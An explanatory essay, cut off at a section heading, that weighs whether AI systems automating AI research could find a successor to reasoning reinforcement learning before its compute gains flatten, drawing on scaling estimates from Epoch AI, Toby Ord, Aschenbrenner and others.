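# Would automated AI research make the limits of reinforcement learning irrelevant?

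## The reinforcement learning runway and automated AI research

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in stages. Since late 2024, much of the improvement has come from a late stage that uses reinforcement learning (RL), a form of training by trial and reward, to teach models to reason through problems in mathematics and programming. Companies have increased spending on this stage very quickly from a very low base, and several analysts expect its cheap gains to run out once it costs as much as the rest of training. Others think this will hardly matter because AI systems will soon do AI research themselves and find a new way to make progress before those gains run out.

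### How a language model learns to reason

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next tokens slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and common patterns of argument.

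Reasoning RL comes later, and a single problem is enough to show how it works. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave one in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its account of how it trained a reasoning model: for a number a greater than 1, find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model writes 16 separate attempts, each a stretch of working that ends in a final answer. A simple program compares each final answer with the known correct one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It pays no attention to the working. (DeepSeek also rewarded attempts for following a set format, which the example leaves aside.)

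Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, so the average reward is 0.25. DeepSeek's algorithm scores each attempt by subtracting that average from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, which is about 0.43. A correct attempt scores about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the choices in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable, and moves on to other problems. DeepSeek ran 10,400 such steps with 32 problems in each, or about 5.3 million attempts. Over that run, the model's accuracy on AIME, a selective American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check and revise its own working, although DeepSeek had given it no worked examples of such behaviour at this stage.

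Under this scoring rule, if all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, every attempt equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Reasoning RL therefore needs a steady supply of problems that the model can solve some of the time, with answers that a program can check. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that it also needs a pretrained model to start from, because a model with random parameters would almost never produce a correct answer. Between pretraining and RL, many developers add supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples.

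### Why researchers count scaling in factors of ten

The gains from both kinds of training grow roughly with the logarithm of the computing power, or compute, used. Shen and colleagues write the relationship for reasoning RL as R(C) = R₀ + B × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀), where C is RL compute, R is performance, and R₀ is performance at some reference amount C₀. Each tenfold increase in C adds the same amount, B, to performance. Going from 1 unit of compute to 10 improves performance as much as going from 10 to 100, though the first step takes 9 extra units and the second takes 90. Researchers therefore measure scale-ups in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. OpenAI published a chart of this relationship for o1, its first reasoning model. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord reads the chart as showing that a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised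 o1's AIME score from about 33% to about 66%, or about 17 points for each factor of ten.

Logarithmic returns are nearly prohibitive for a mature method, but a method that starts with very little compute can scale up for a while before total compute rises much. In Ord's illustration, RL starts at about 1% of pretraining compute. The table applies his arithmetic to four tenfold increases in RL compute, with pretraining compute fixed at 1.

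| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

If the logarithmic relationship holds, each row brings the same improvement. Moving from the first row to the second raises the total training cost by 9%, while moving from the third to the fourth multiplies it by more than five. After that, each tenfold increase in RL raises the total cost nearly tenfold.

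Further tenfold increases in RL compute will take longer as well as cost more. According to a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, OpenAI released o3 four months after its predecessor, o1, with ten times the compute, a figure that almost certainly counts only the reasoning stage. Total training compute for the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. RL compute can grow much faster than that while it is a small share of the total. Once it makes up nearly all of the total, it can grow only as fast as the total does, and at fourfold a year a tenfold increase takes about 20 months instead of four.

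RL's initial share of compute is uncertain even for DeepSeek, which disclosed more than most. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the RL stage of DeepSeek's run at 3.75% of its pretraining compute, while Epoch AI puts it at about 20%. These estimates differ by roughly 0.7 orders of magnitude, which is much of one row in the table.

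### The runway and its end

The runway is how much further developers can scale reasoning RL before the gains no longer justify the cost. It is most naturally measured in orders of magnitude. Flattening is the point at which the gains from scaling reasoning RL slow markedly. The rising cost shown in the table is one cause of flattening, and would be even if the logarithmic relationship held forever.

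The relationship does not hold forever on any fixed set of problems. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) on RL runs and found that performance follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) − R₀ = (A − R₀) × 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

In this formula, R₀ is performance at the start, A is the ceiling that performance approaches with unlimited compute, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain. B sets how steep the curve is, so it has a different meaning here than in the formula above. When B is 1, a model trained with 10 times C_mid has made 91% of the possible gain, and one trained with 100 times C_mid has made 99%. The logarithmic rule describes the middle of this curve, where most published runs fall.

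Two findings make it harder to predict from the curve when RL will reach its limit. Khatri and colleagues found that the ceiling depends on the training recipe. Running the model's last layer at higher numerical precision, a seemingly minor change, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A plateau under one recipe therefore need not be a plateau for reasoning RL in general. Shen and colleagues trained small models on chess, which made it practical to vary both pretraining and RL, and found that models with longer pretraining improved faster under RL. In their smallest test case, the best share of compute to use for RL rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. Chess models with at most a billion parameters are very different from commercial systems, though a smaller test on mathematical text showed the same pattern. If the pattern carries over, better pretraining also lengthens the runway.

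Developers may also struggle to find, write or generate enough suitable problems, as Epoch AI warned. The zero scores described above explain why these problems have to keep getting harder as the model improves. Estimates of how much runway remains differ partly because analysts give these limits different weights.

### Paradigms and algorithmic progress

A paradigm here means a way of turning compute into capability, such as pretraining or reasoning RL. A successor paradigm takes over when gains from an earlier one level off.

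People also use the word "paradigm" more loosely. Scott Alexander's blog post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) lists landmarks from neural networks in the 1950s, through deep learning in 2010 and the transformer in 2017 (the network design used by today's leading language models), to step-by-step reasoning in 2024. These landmarks differ greatly in size. Reasoning RL kept the transformer and the pretrained model and added a training stage. Replacing the transformer would be a much larger discovery, so someone who expects AI systems to find "the next paradigm" should say which kind of change they mean.

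Algorithmic progress means reaching the same capability with less compute, without a change of paradigm. Researchers express it as a compute-equivalent gain. To calculate one, Epoch AI fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for a family of OpenAI models, then estimated how much pretraining compute GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, would have needed to match o1. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much. Across several benchmarks and models, the central estimate was about tenfold, with a wide range. Part of the gain came from letting the models write longer answers.

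By that measure, reasoning RL looks like a single large piece of algorithmic progress, and Epoch AI called it both a major algorithmic innovation and more of a general paradigm shift. Efficiency gains and paradigm shifts affect the table above differently. A trick that makes RL ten times more efficient lets developers reach one more row with the same compute, so it lengthens the runway by an order of magnitude. A successor paradigm starts a new table, whose first row takes little compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) counts both as "software advances", along with better data and better code. That grouping suits the paper's question, which is whether AI progress as a whole could speed up. The runway question requires separating the two, because evidence that AI systems can find efficiency gains is not yet evidence that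 they can find a successor.

### AI that speeds up researchers and AI that replaces them

"Automated AI research" can also mean very different things. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses "AI R&D automation" for any use of AI that accelerates AI research and development, up to "full automation", in which AI systems drive the entire process. The report deliberately does not draw a clean line between helping researchers and replacing them. The argument about the runway depends on that distinction, so it is better to reserve "automated AI research" for AI systems that do the whole job, from choosing questions to judging results, with little or no human help.

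Toner and colleagues distinguish research engineers from research scientists. Engineers write code, run experiments, fix bugs and build datasets. Scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas deserve compute. AI systems were used for engineering first and have progressed furthest there. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May but still had large gaps in choosing goals. It calls the missing skill research taste, which means knowing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. According to later Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, the share of the company's research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in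 August. These are the company's own measurements, and people still set the direction of the supervised work.

If an AI assistant instantly did the coding and experiments that take up nine tenths of a researcher's time, she could direct ten times as many projects, but she would still have to supply the good directions. If AI systems could supply the directions too, the number of researchers would depend on how many copies of the model a company's chips can run, and Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer could run the equivalent of millions. Anthropic argues that AI assistance would produce compounding acceleration even if people still chose the directions, since most progress is incremental. That is plausible for algorithmic progress but less obviously true of a successor paradigm, and Anthropic itself observes that ideas of that size arrive years apart.

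### The argument that the runway does not matter

The disputed argument is that AI systems will take over AI research before the gains from reasoning RL flatten. The automated researchers would then find a successor paradigm, and developers would scale it up in time to prevent a slowdown. The length of the runway would therefore not matter.

The argument requires less than the better-known idea of an intelligence explosion, in which automated research compresses years of progress into months. It only requires progress to keep its pace, so a person can accept it while doubting that an explosion will happen. Someone who expects an eventual explosion can also think that a slow period will come first.

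The conclusion has a strong reading and a weak one, and people who dispute it often have different ones in mind. On the strong reading, the runway has no effect on forecasts, so two forecasters who disagree only about whether reasoning RL has one order of magnitude left or four should name the same date for any given level of AI capability. On the weak reading, their dates should differ, but by less than if only people did AI research.

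If a scaled-up successor to reasoning RL is ready before reasoning RL flattens, there is no slowdown. Otherwise, the slowdown lasts until the successor is ready. The strong reading requires the successor to be ready first for every runway length that a reasonable person might believe in. That is a demanding condition, since with a short enough runway reasoning RL would flatten almost immediately. An early flattening could also delay the successor, because reasoning RL is one of the main things making AI systems better at research.

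The weak reading can hold even with much more doubt about each step. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that automation arrives first, a 70% chance that a successor is then found, and a 70% chance that developers then scale it in time. The chance that all three happen is about 34%. The runway still shapes the forecast in the other 66% of cases, so the forecaster has to account for it, but ignoring the 34% would give the runway too much weight.

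Expert opinion does not settle the question. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, participants with strong views fell into two clusters, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced AI and the other expecting slower progress that levels off much earlier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would make six years' worth of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in only two. Even in scenarios where AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects, they put the chance at 18%. That estimate is for a dramatic acceleration, so it is weak evidence about whether automated research could merely hold off a slowdown.

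Forecasters who expect very capable AI within a few years usually extend recent trends, which come from a period when each tenfold increase in RL was cheap. If the strong reading of the argument holds, they can extend those trends unchanged past the point where RL flattens. If the argument fails, their forecasts have to include a slowdown that starts when RL flattens and lasts until something else takes over. The length of the runway determines when that slowdown starts.

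## The case that the runway sets the pace of progress

Two analysts have argued from public figures that the runway is short. In May 2025, Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated how long RL compute could keep growing at its early rate. That October, Toby Ord calculated how little each further increase would help. The strongest case for an approaching slowdown combines their estimates with the history of pretraining. In an earlier essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord noted that much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from multiplying pretraining compute by 1,000,000. GPT-4.5 multiplied it by another ten, and OpenAI then quietly retired the model. If RL has driven progress since pretraining stalled, progress should slow once RL compute can no longer grow quickly, unless something replaces it.

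### How soon RL catches up with total compute

Josh You's estimate depends on how fast RL compute and total training compute grow, and on the starting gap between them. At the pace OpenAI set between o1 and o3, RL compute would grow by three orders of magnitude a year. Total training compute grows fourfold a year, or about 0.6 orders of magnitude, so the gap would close by about 2.4 orders of magnitude a year.

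The size of the gap was harder to establish because OpenAI had not published o1's RL compute, so Josh You used DeepSeek-R1, whose benchmark scores were close to o1's. His colleague at Epoch AI, Ege Erdil, had estimated that R1's RL stage took about 6 × 10²³ operations (the individual calculations used to measure compute), generated about 2 trillion tokens and cost around $1 million. The largest training runs of the time exceeded 10²⁶ operations, so R1's RL stage was at least 2.2 orders of magnitude smaller. That gap would close in about eleven months. If o1 used as much RL compute as R1, o3 had already covered one of those orders of magnitude, which leaves about six months. Josh You wrote that the gap would close "perhaps within a year", and he thought progress in reasoning models might then slow along with the growth in their compute.

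Other published figures were less help. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used about 10²³ operations for RL, less than 1% of the compute used to pretrain its base model, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used under 10²⁰, less than 0.01%. Both scored well on benchmarks, but they had first learned from worked examples written by other reasoning models, so they are weak evidence of how much RL it takes to push the frontier forward. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were racing to spend hundreds of millions and then billions. Josh You inferred that RL spending was still well short of hundreds of millions of dollars, which would buy more than 10²⁶ operations.

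He noted that better data or algorithms might have caused most of the progress in reasoning models so far, in which case slower growth in compute would matter less and his conclusion could fail. Other caveats could mean a shorter runway. Developers may have to run many parallel experiments to learn which problems and rewards work, and if that overhead lasts, it would use up compute that the headline figures leave out. He was also very uncertain how well training on mathematics and code carries over to less clearly defined work. He thought RL could very likely produce models better than o3, because OpenAI's researchers could see the next models coming and were confident. He expected further scaling, though probably not by many orders of magnitude.

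At xAI, RL compute caught up with pretraining compute almost at once. When the company launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart with about equal compute for the two stages. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), the coding-software company Cursor disclosed that it used more compute for RL on its Composer 1.5 model than for pretraining the base model. This is a company blog post and so a weak source. It makes the same claim about leading developers in general, but they have mostly kept such figures confidential.

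### What each tenfold increase buys

Ord asked how much capability a developer gets for that compute. He compared RL with inference compute, which is the compute a model uses while answering a question and which grows mainly with the length of its working. OpenAI's launch chart for o1 had a panel for each. A hundredfold increase in inference compute took the model from about 20% to about 80% on AIME, or 30 points for each factor of ten. The slope of the RL panel is roughly half that, at about 17 points for each factor of ten. Going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would therefore take twice as many factors of ten, or about 10,000 times the compute.

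Ord checked this against OpenAI's chart for o3, where four orders of magnitude more RL compute raised the score on another version of AIME from about 26% to 88%. He also compared finished models and found that o3, with ten times the RL compute of o1, matched o1's scores with about a third as many tokens. A factor of three is about half an order of magnitude, so the ratio held again. GPT-5 matched o3 with about a third of the tokens, but OpenAI has not published GPT-5's RL compute. Ord assumed another tenfold increase because it would fit the pattern, so that comparison adds no independent support.

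To compare RL with pretraining, he also needed to know how pretraining compares with inference. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took roughly 100 times more pretraining compute. Andy Jones, in a 2021 study of board games, and Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, in a 2023 analysis for Epoch AI, had estimated that 100 times more training improves performance about as much as 1,000 times more inference. By his estimate, RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, so matching one GPT step would take about 1,000,000 times more RL compute.

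| Gain | By pretraining | By inference | By RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The step from o1 to o3 | | 3 times | 10 times |
| AIME score from 20% to 80% | | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| One GPT-sized jump | 100 times | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

The bottom row is by far the least certain. Ord called it an educated guess, and it comes from multiplying two exchange rates that different people measured on different tasks. Any error factor in the inference figure is also squared in the RL figure. For example, if 100 times more training were worth 300 times more inference, the RL figure would fall from 1,000,000 to about 100,000.

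The cost of each row depends on how large RL already is relative to pretraining. While RL uses about 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL adds a one-time 9% to training compute, whereas getting the same gain through inference would triple the cost of every answer the company sells. Once RL equals pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the training bill by 5.5 for no larger a benefit. Ord estimates that by autumn 2025 developers had scaled RL about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training cost. The next millionfold increase would cost a million times as much. For xAI, which trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips, that would mean replacing each chip with five new data centres of the same size and then using five years of the world's electricity.

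Ord soon revised his estimate of how many cheap steps remained. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published in October 2025, he allowed for one more jump in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, from a further tenfold increase in RL. In the paper version a month later, he allowed for "another jump or two" from an increase of 10 or 100 times. He expected progress after that to come from giving models more time on each problem, which raises costs for every user without making the models more intelligent.

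### The supply of checkable problems

Money is only one limit. Epoch AI's estimate of the RL compute for Phi-4-reasoning starts from Microsoft's 90 training steps, each with 64 problems and 8 attempts per problem. At about 10,000 tokens per attempt, a rough reading from a graph, that makes 460 million tokens. At 6 operations per token for each of the model's 14 billion parameters, the total is about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. To use ten times more compute, a developer needs at least one of more problems, more passes over the same problems, more attempts per problem, longer attempts or a larger model.

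It is hard to increase the supply of useful problems because, under DeepSeek's scoring rule, a model learns almost nothing from problems that are far too hard or far too easy for it. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, all 16 attempts fail in 85% of groups, and if it solves the problem 99% of the time, all 16 succeed equally often. As the model improves, some useful problems become too easy. Mathematics and code offer many problems with checkable answers, but law, management and research strategy mostly do not.

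Reusing problems stretches the supply. According to *Learning from Less* (2026), researchers who trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics in 2025 found that up to 25 passes over the same problems worked nearly as well as fresh ones. Reuse therefore lets a developer spend about 1.4 orders of magnitude more compute on the same problems, but this gain is available only once. Khatri and colleagues used one set of about 53,000 mathematics problems for their main experiments and scaled compute by repeating it. Their longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. They also found that the performance ceiling rose when they permanently dropped each problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time, which means that a fixed set shrinks during training.

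Longer attempts and larger models can also use more compute on the same problems. Khatri and colleagues found that increasing the limit on an attempt from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but raised the eventual ceiling on performance. So the number of problems need not grow as fast as compute, at least in mathematics. The supply of problems is likely to be a tighter limit for the strongest models, which have the fewest problems left that are hard enough, and in fields where a person has to check the answers. AI systems that write good problems themselves would loosen this limit, which is part of the opposing case.

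### Replies to the estimates

The fullest response to Ord is Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026). Epoch AI agrees that RL's gains come largely with longer outputs, and that where a model can already solve a task by working longer, extra inference is often the more efficient way to use compute. It disagrees about how much Ord's evidence can support, because he read slopes off a small number of points in charts that OpenAI had published without numbers on the compute axis. The missing numbers are now somewhat less of a problem, since Ord's paper version includes an OpenAI chart with the axis labelled, which confirms the hundredfold range. But the points are still few, nearly all concern one company, and the training curves cover only one mathematics competition.

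Epoch AI's more important objection is that better algorithms can change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best recipe improved more than twice as much with each tenfold increase in compute as GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1. Those runs were far smaller than OpenAI's, but OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it cost so little, so some easy improvements probably remained. If a better algorithm doubled the slope in Ord's calculation, RL would be as efficient as inference, and a GPT-sized jump would take 1,000 times more RL compute instead of 1,000,000. At fourfold growth a year, that would take about five years instead of ten. This is a large correction to Ord's figure, but one GPT-sized jump every five years would still be slow. Efficiency would have to keep improving every year to remove the slowdown.

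Epoch AI has stronger evidence on deployment costs. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at around a third of the cost after allowing for its higher price per token. Epoch AI adds that cheap models may look better on benchmarks than in use, and that the trend could slow once models become too small for general work. Falling prices weaken Ord's claim about a lasting burden on users. They weaken his argument about training less, though RL runs would also become cheaper because they consist largely of generating attempts.

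Research on how RL scales supports both sides. Khatri and colleagues could closely predict the second half of a run from a curve fitted to the first half, so a developer with a stable recipe can see a plateau coming. They also trained a much larger model, which outperformed the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of its RL compute. A plateau may therefore be a limit of the model's size, and a developer can raise it by spending more on pretraining. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, expected companies to do this. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes him as saying that pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns". He expected companies to scale the two together once a tenfold increase in RL costs as much as one in pretraining. McGrew accepts that RL's fast growth will end, but his argument implies that progress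 would then continue at the pace of total compute.

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained small agents to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. The average game score did not extrapolate well to larger runs. When the researchers instead rated the agents by how often each outscored the others on the same levels, the rating rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and they could predict it at up to 100 times the compute of their smaller experiments. The same training can thus look smooth or irregular depending on the measure, which is a reason to distrust any single curve. In Craftax, the best model size also did not rise steadily with compute, and the team doubts that scaling laws exist for every RL environment. Their largest run used 10¹⁹ operations, about 1/60,000 of Epoch AI's estimate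 for R1, so the study is more a warning about method than a forecast for language models.

### What has happened since the forecasts

Both forecasts are now old enough to check against results. The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. In data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024. The best non-reasoning models had gained 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI estimated each rate by fitting a line only to models that held the record when they came out, which included 13 reasoning models and 10 non-reasoning models.

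The record rose by about 15 points a year both before and after GPT-5. It went from 136.6 with o1-mini in September 2024 to 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025, then to 162.5 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. On Josh You's timetable, RL should have caught up with total compute by about the spring of 2026, so a slowdown might have begun to show in the second period, but it did not. No other model in the data had beaten Fable 5 by 1 September, 84 days later, but that is a shorter wait than the 104 days between o1 and the next record-holder, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

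The index also fits poorly with Ord's expectation of one or two more cheap jumps. It rose 4.4 points from o1 to o3, which used ten times the RL compute, and 2.9 points from o3 to GPT-5, where Ord assumed another tenfold increase. At those rates, the 12.5 points between GPT-5 and Fable 5 would have taken three or four more tenfold increases in ten months. Total training compute, growing fourfold a year, would have risen only about threefold in that time. The comparison is rough because index points may not rise evenly with the logarithm of RL compute, but it suggests that RL became much more efficient, as Epoch AI had argued, or that other inputs produced much of the gain.

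Progress could have flattened recently without this being visible in the index. Epoch AI's trend line reaches 168.8 on 3 December 2026, with a 90% prediction interval from 165.2 to 175.0 for a record-setting model released then. Such a model could fall 3.6 points below the line without looking unusual. If the pace of progress halved, the shortfall would take about six months to grow that large, so a slowdown that began in autumn 2026 might not stand out until the following spring.

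The latest evidence points towards faster progress, although it concerns a single company. According to the website Globaia, an assessment published by the evaluation organisation METR on 5 November 2026 estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR's benchmark figure includes unreleased models, and METR warned that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal. The estimate is weak evidence about RL, since a doubling could come from any part of Anthropic's research.

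The same difficulty affects the index as a whole. There is some evidence that RL caused the faster pace. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI found that three of four measures sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allows a model five submissions and no outside tools. Developers have not focused their RL on this setting. Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, so it could easily have missed a change. AJ Kourabi and Dylan Patel of the industry research firm SemiAnalysis also credited RL, writing in January 2026 that major gains were coming from increases in RL compute. In another analysis, however, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

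In a comment on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Matheus Popst argued that the acceleration came at least 18 months before AI coding tools could have helped researchers much, so the tools are unlikely to have caused it. He suggested that the acceleration may be temporary because companies are scaling expensive methods from very low baselines. If he is right, the pace might fall back towards the 6 points a year of the non-reasoning models, less than half the recent rate, once that scaling flattens. It would probably stay somewhat above 6 points, since developers would keep their RL gains and go on improving their algorithms.

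A steady rise in the index cannot confirm or refute this, because developers change many things between one record-holder and the next. They may pretrain a larger model, run more RL, write better training problems, find a more efficient algorithm and let the model work longer on each answer. The index measures only the combined effect of these changes, so it could keep rising 14 points a year even if RL's contribution shrank and another input's grew. Using more compute on each answer can raise the index by itself. OpenAI's Pro versions, which do this, scored higher than the standard versions by 1.8 points for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. At the recent pace, those differences equal six to eleven weeks of progress.

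Some of the gain can't be credited to any one input. In their chess experiments, Shen and colleagues found that the improvement from each tenfold increase in RL grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of pretraining text. Suppose a model has had three tenfold increases in RL, each worth 4 points, for a total of 12. A fourth would add 4 points. Enough extra pretraining to make each increase worth 5 points would instead add 3. Doing both would bring the total to 20, a gain of 8 points, which is one more than the two separate gains combined. Even a company with complete records of its own training runs would have no single correct way to divide that extra point between RL and pretraining.

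## The case that automated researchers would find what comes next

People who expect automated research to make the limits of RL irrelevant can accept nearly all of the forecasts above, including that another tenfold increase in RL costs far more than it did in 2024 and that good training problems are hard to come by. But they expect AI systems to be doing the research by the time RL reaches those limits, and they think very large numbers of these systems would quickly find a way around them.

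### The premises

The argument has three premises: AI systems take over AI research before gains from reasoning RL flatten, they discover something that restores progress, and developers scale up the discovery in time.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that AI would take over AI research in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. In the second essay, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he described an AI researcher's job as reading the literature, coming up with questions, running experiments, interpreting the results and repeating the process. All of this happens on a computer, so automating it would not require robots or physical laboratories. Extrapolating from past progress, he thought AI systems could easily match the best human researchers by the end of 2027. He said the last tenth of the job might be especially hard to automate,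 but guessed that this would add only a couple of years.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more guarded in May 2026. In issue 455 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, he concluded from public papers and products that the pieces were in place to automate the engineering side of AI development. He thought models might also come to replace people in finding new research paths, "if scaling trends continue". That condition would fail if reasoning RL is what makes models more creative and it levels off before they can do this, so the limits of RL could still matter.

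Aschenbrenner argues that automated researchers could make discoveries partly because some of the field's largest advances look simple in hindsight. One was to rescale the numbers passing through a network so that training stays stable. Another was to have a layer output f(x) + x instead of f(x), so that it only has to learn a correction to its input. He attributed a third to fixing an error in earlier work on how to scale models. An AI system could plausibly propose any of these, but a short description of a successful idea leaves out the ones that failed. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025), a paper from Meta, reviews four past shifts, from image recognition to reasoning models, and reports that each took significant effort and many dead ends. Automated researchers would therefore also have to be good at discarding bad ideas, or fast enough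 to try most of them.

Aschenbrenner estimated that the chips of 2027 could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, which might compress a decade of algorithmic progress, or five orders of magnitude, into a year or less. In his estimate, a millionfold increase in research effort makes progress only about ten times faster, largely because the extra researchers bring no extra compute for experiments.

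He also expected automated researchers to develop better intuitions than people have, by reading every paper and learning from every past experiment. Anthropic has suggested that research taste may be a skill that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny. To test this, its staff collected 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. They showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the person had chosen better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best model of April 2026 won 64%.

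The staff had picked moments when the person chose badly. In 127 other cases, where the person's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The results show that models are getting better at judging the next step in an investigation, but finding a successor paradigm probably depends more on the separate skill of choosing which investigation to begin.

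In a post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gave a simple reason to expect a new discovery to scale up faster than the transformer did. Five years passed between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time building up to the necessary scale. They now have the chips, so he expects that any leading company willing to bet on a new paradigm could quickly give it enough compute. This is plausible for a method that runs well on today's chips and learns from data that companies already hold.

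A full-sized training run would still take time. The research organisation Forethought, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, lists the months needed to train each generation of models as one of two major obstacles to very fast progress, along with fixed compute for experiments. It thinks developers could plausibly work around both, because better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments and training runs need. Aschenbrenner suggested using one of his five orders of magnitude to speed up training, so that a three-month run would take about nine days.

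### Who makes the whole argument

Neither Aschenbrenner nor the other writers here present these premises together as a reply to RL flattening. Aschenbrenner could hardly have done so, since he wrote three months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The closest problem he discusses is the "data wall", the prospect that pretraining would run out of internet text. In his first essay, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he expected human researchers to get past it with synthetic data, self-play and RL before research was automated. He also allowed "a very real chance" that progress would stall there. His essays better support the view that people can find a successor in time than the view that AI systems will. He did suggest, though, that automated researchers might begin by finding a way to use RL that was worth a couple of orders of magnitude.

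AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, came closer. By January 2027 in the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain has a model, Agent-2, that is almost as good as the best human experts at research engineering. Its research taste equals that of a scientist at the 25th percentile of the company's staff. With its help, algorithmic progress runs three times as fast. By March, thousands of copies are helping OpenBrain make major algorithmic advances, which go into the next model. The story has automation, discovery and rapid scaling in the right order, but gains from reasoning RL have not flattened when the discoveries arrive. The discoveries speed up progress that was already fast, so the story doesn't show whether they would have come in time if progress had slowed.

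The group itself regarded events after 2026 as much less certain, and thought they could plausibly unfold up to about five times faster or slower. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecast the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. A significant reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before full automation. Smaller early speedups weaken the argument because full automation arrives later and researchers get less help in the meantime.

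Anthropic endorses only part of this argument. In one of its three scenarios for the future, scaling stops delivering good research judgment. Anthropic wrote that getting past this would take a new idea, such as a replacement for the transformer, but it did not claim that Claude would supply the idea. It considers this scenario unlikely because none of the capabilities it measures has slowed down yet. That is a reason to expect scaling to keep working for a long time, but it is not evidence about what would happen once scaling stopped working.

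Weston and Foerster think that people and AI systems working together would find the missing paradigm shifts faster than people alone. They oppose full automation as a goal because they think it is neither the fastest nor the safest way to very capable AI. Their position partly supports the argument, because discovery could speed up well before AI systems can do the whole job. They don't estimate how large the speedup would be.

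People in online discussions propose scaling language models until they are competent researchers, having many copies search for better algorithms and architectures, training at large scale whatever they find, and repeating the process. This is a conjecture about what a large search would find, and the people who propose it usually don't estimate when gains from reasoning RL will flatten.

### Faster progress or a different kind of progress

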